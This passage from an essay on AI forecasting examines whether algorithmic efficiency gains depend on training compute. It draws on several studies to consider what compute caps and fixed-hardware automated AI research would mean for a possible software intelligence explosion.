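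How much this matters depends on how strongly an idea's gain rises with compute. If an idea had the exponent advantage that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the Transformer over the LSTM, going from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOPs would multiply its gain by about 200. With the 4 per cent improvement in the exponent that Chen and colleagues found within the Transformer family, the gain would be multiplied by only 1.7. The argument is therefore much stronger for rare changes of architecture than for most of what researchers publish.

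Tillman's other reason is that larger budgets open up new sets of improvements that nobody could have found before. There is less evidence for this. Tillman offers analogies, such as that organising 10,000 people well brings greater gains than organising ten, and describes them as philosophical arguments. The history of post-training is more relevant. Anson Ho suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback and training on reasoning would plausibly have been wasted on a model the size of GPT-2 but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. If so, a policy that let compute grow would have to keep suppressing new kinds of technique, including some unknown to regulators.

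### Finding ideas with small experiments

An idea that only helps at large scale may look useless in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute would make such ideas harder to discover as well as less valuable, and that some algorithms may even reduce performance at small scale but improve it at large scale. This would slow progress much only if researchers also could not predict large-scale results from small ones. Small experiments were enough to show the Transformer's advantage, but Kaplan and colleagues drew the wrong conclusion from them about how to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text.

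Barnett's study covers a broader sample of 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors, and adds up the compute reported in each original paper. The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs, including the models trained to test individual parts of the design, and those in the RMSNorm paper took 1.4 × 10^20. Nine of the innovations needed almost no training, mostly because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently, but some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, used equipment with the capacity of about 50 H100s.

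Barnett then found that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations if their own compute had been limited to the amount used to train GPT-2, and about half if it had been limited to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This contradicts Tillman's argument less directly than it seems to, because Barnett looks at whether researchers could have found an idea, while Tillman looks at how much the idea would save them. Researchers limited to eight GPUs could have invented the Transformer, but they would have gained much less from it than a large developer did.

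The count also gives every innovation the same weight. If a few ideas produced most of the gain, the cap's effect depends on whether it would have blocked those ideas, and it would not have blocked the Transformer. However, the study may understate the cap's effect because it leaves out failed experiments, the earlier research each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale. The last omission is the most serious here, because developers rely on those tests when deciding whether to use an idea in a frontier run. The sample also excludes post-training and anything that closed laboratories kept secret.

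The compute used for innovations that needed real training rose about 2.5-fold a year (confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Compute per dollar improved only 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. The largest training runs grew faster, at about 4.2-fold a year, so the experiments behind published innovations were shrinking relative to the frontier. This is some evidence that small experiments remain useful. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 10^24 FLOPs, and a cap at that level on a researcher's total compute would start to limit discovery too.

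### Automated research on a fixed amount of compute

AI systems already write most of the code at leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. A software intelligence explosion is a scenario in which AI systems improve the algorithms behind their successors, the successors do better research, and progress keeps accelerating without more hardware.

Researchers often measure this feedback with a number r, the returns to research effort. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^r. Once AI systems do all of the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back,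 progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

Cunningham and colleagues show that when progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If rising compute caused part of the measured growth in efficiency, the estimate of r is too high for a world with fixed compute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that holding training compute constant might halve the rate of algorithmic progress, which would halve r, and says that this "could very plausibly block" the explosion. Halving the estimates above gives a range of 0.6 to 0.95, all below the threshold. Tillman's doubling times of 7 and 13 months imply a slightly smaller reduction, to between 0.65 and 1.02.

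The same correction raises the threshold calculated by Cunningham and colleagues. They assume r is 1 and find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made research at least 15 per cent more productive. With r at 0.5, the threshold would be about 31 per cent. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point is 9 per cent and think it has been rising. The estimate is based on a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic staff, which Cunningham and colleagues think is too high.

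All of this has the same problem as the fixed-compute doubling times, which apply to a budget of 10^18 FLOPs and depend on one invention. We can't use them to estimate how fast automated researchers would improve algorithms at 10^26 FLOPs.

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show how the bottleneck could work. Forecasters usually write capability C as

C = A·T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The alternative is

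C = min(A, T)·T.

Suppose T is 100. Improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, just as in the usual model. Improving A further, from 100 to a million, adds nothing to capability until T grows. Automated researchers in this world could produce a huge number of better algorithms and have no computer large enough to benefit from them.

Cunningham and colleagues say that the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show conclusively that the usual model is wrong. That claim is too strong for results that rest on extrapolating an LSTM's performance across several orders of magnitude. Their reply to the bottleneck argument is that developers may have found algorithms that favour large budgets because their budgets were growing, which left them little reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, or if an AI system had to improve itself on fixed hardware, research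 might turn to algorithms that make better use of the available compute, a response economists call directed technical change.

Anson Ho is more doubtful that such algorithms are easy to find, and asks why people haven't already found them if so. Under the theory of directed technical change, the answer is that few people were looking. The speedrun's large gains at a small scale give this explanation some support, although many came from borrowed ideas.

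Results from AI agents working on the same contest are less encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment, published in July 2026, in which agents found improvements cheaply at first but mostly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contestants kept finding improvements at a fairly steady cost. One explanation is that agents find the easy improvements quickly but are much worse at finding the rest. That would weaken the feedback loop even if plenty of gains remained at a fixed scale. This part of the argument is the most likely to go out of date, because it depends on the agents rather than on the algorithms they are looking for.

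Earlier studies assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, while Ho's best guess is tenfold, which makes an explosion more likely. Those studies also ignored the part of that progress that came from larger training runs, and accounting for it makes an explosion less likely. In the formula from Cunningham and colleagues, replacing threefold with tenfold roughly doubles r, which would almost cancel a halving due to fixed compute. Ho nevertheless gives more weight to the bottleneck, and considers an explosion less likely than before but still possible. Ho puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year at about 15 per cent. Ho also takes seriously the possibility that better training data could get around the bottleneck, because building better environments for reinforcement learning might not require larger runs.

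Compute for experiments is a separate limit. A developer with 10^27 FLOPs to spend on research in a year can run at most ten full-scale tests at 10^26 FLOPs each, however many automated researchers it has. If only full-scale tests can identify the best ideas, extra researchers will mostly wait for results. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and automated researchers might learn to extrapolate better.

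Tillman thinks scale dependence could raise or lower a forecast. Efficiency improves more slowly at fixed compute, which is a reason to expect less from automated research. But if each range of compute has its own set of possible improvements, past progress is a poor guide to how many remain in the newest range. Few people have been able to experiment at 10^26 FLOPs, so automated researchers confined to that scale might find many improvements that human researchers had no time to look for.

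The results of automated research could then depend heavily on the starting compute budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that if algorithms steepen the line relating capability to compute, they can raise capability much more at a large fixed budget than at a small one. Tillman likewise suggests that automated research beginning at 10^32 FLOPs might find many algorithms that are out of reach at 10^27. A pause in compute growth would then limit automated research more if it came before the next large increase in training budgets than after it.
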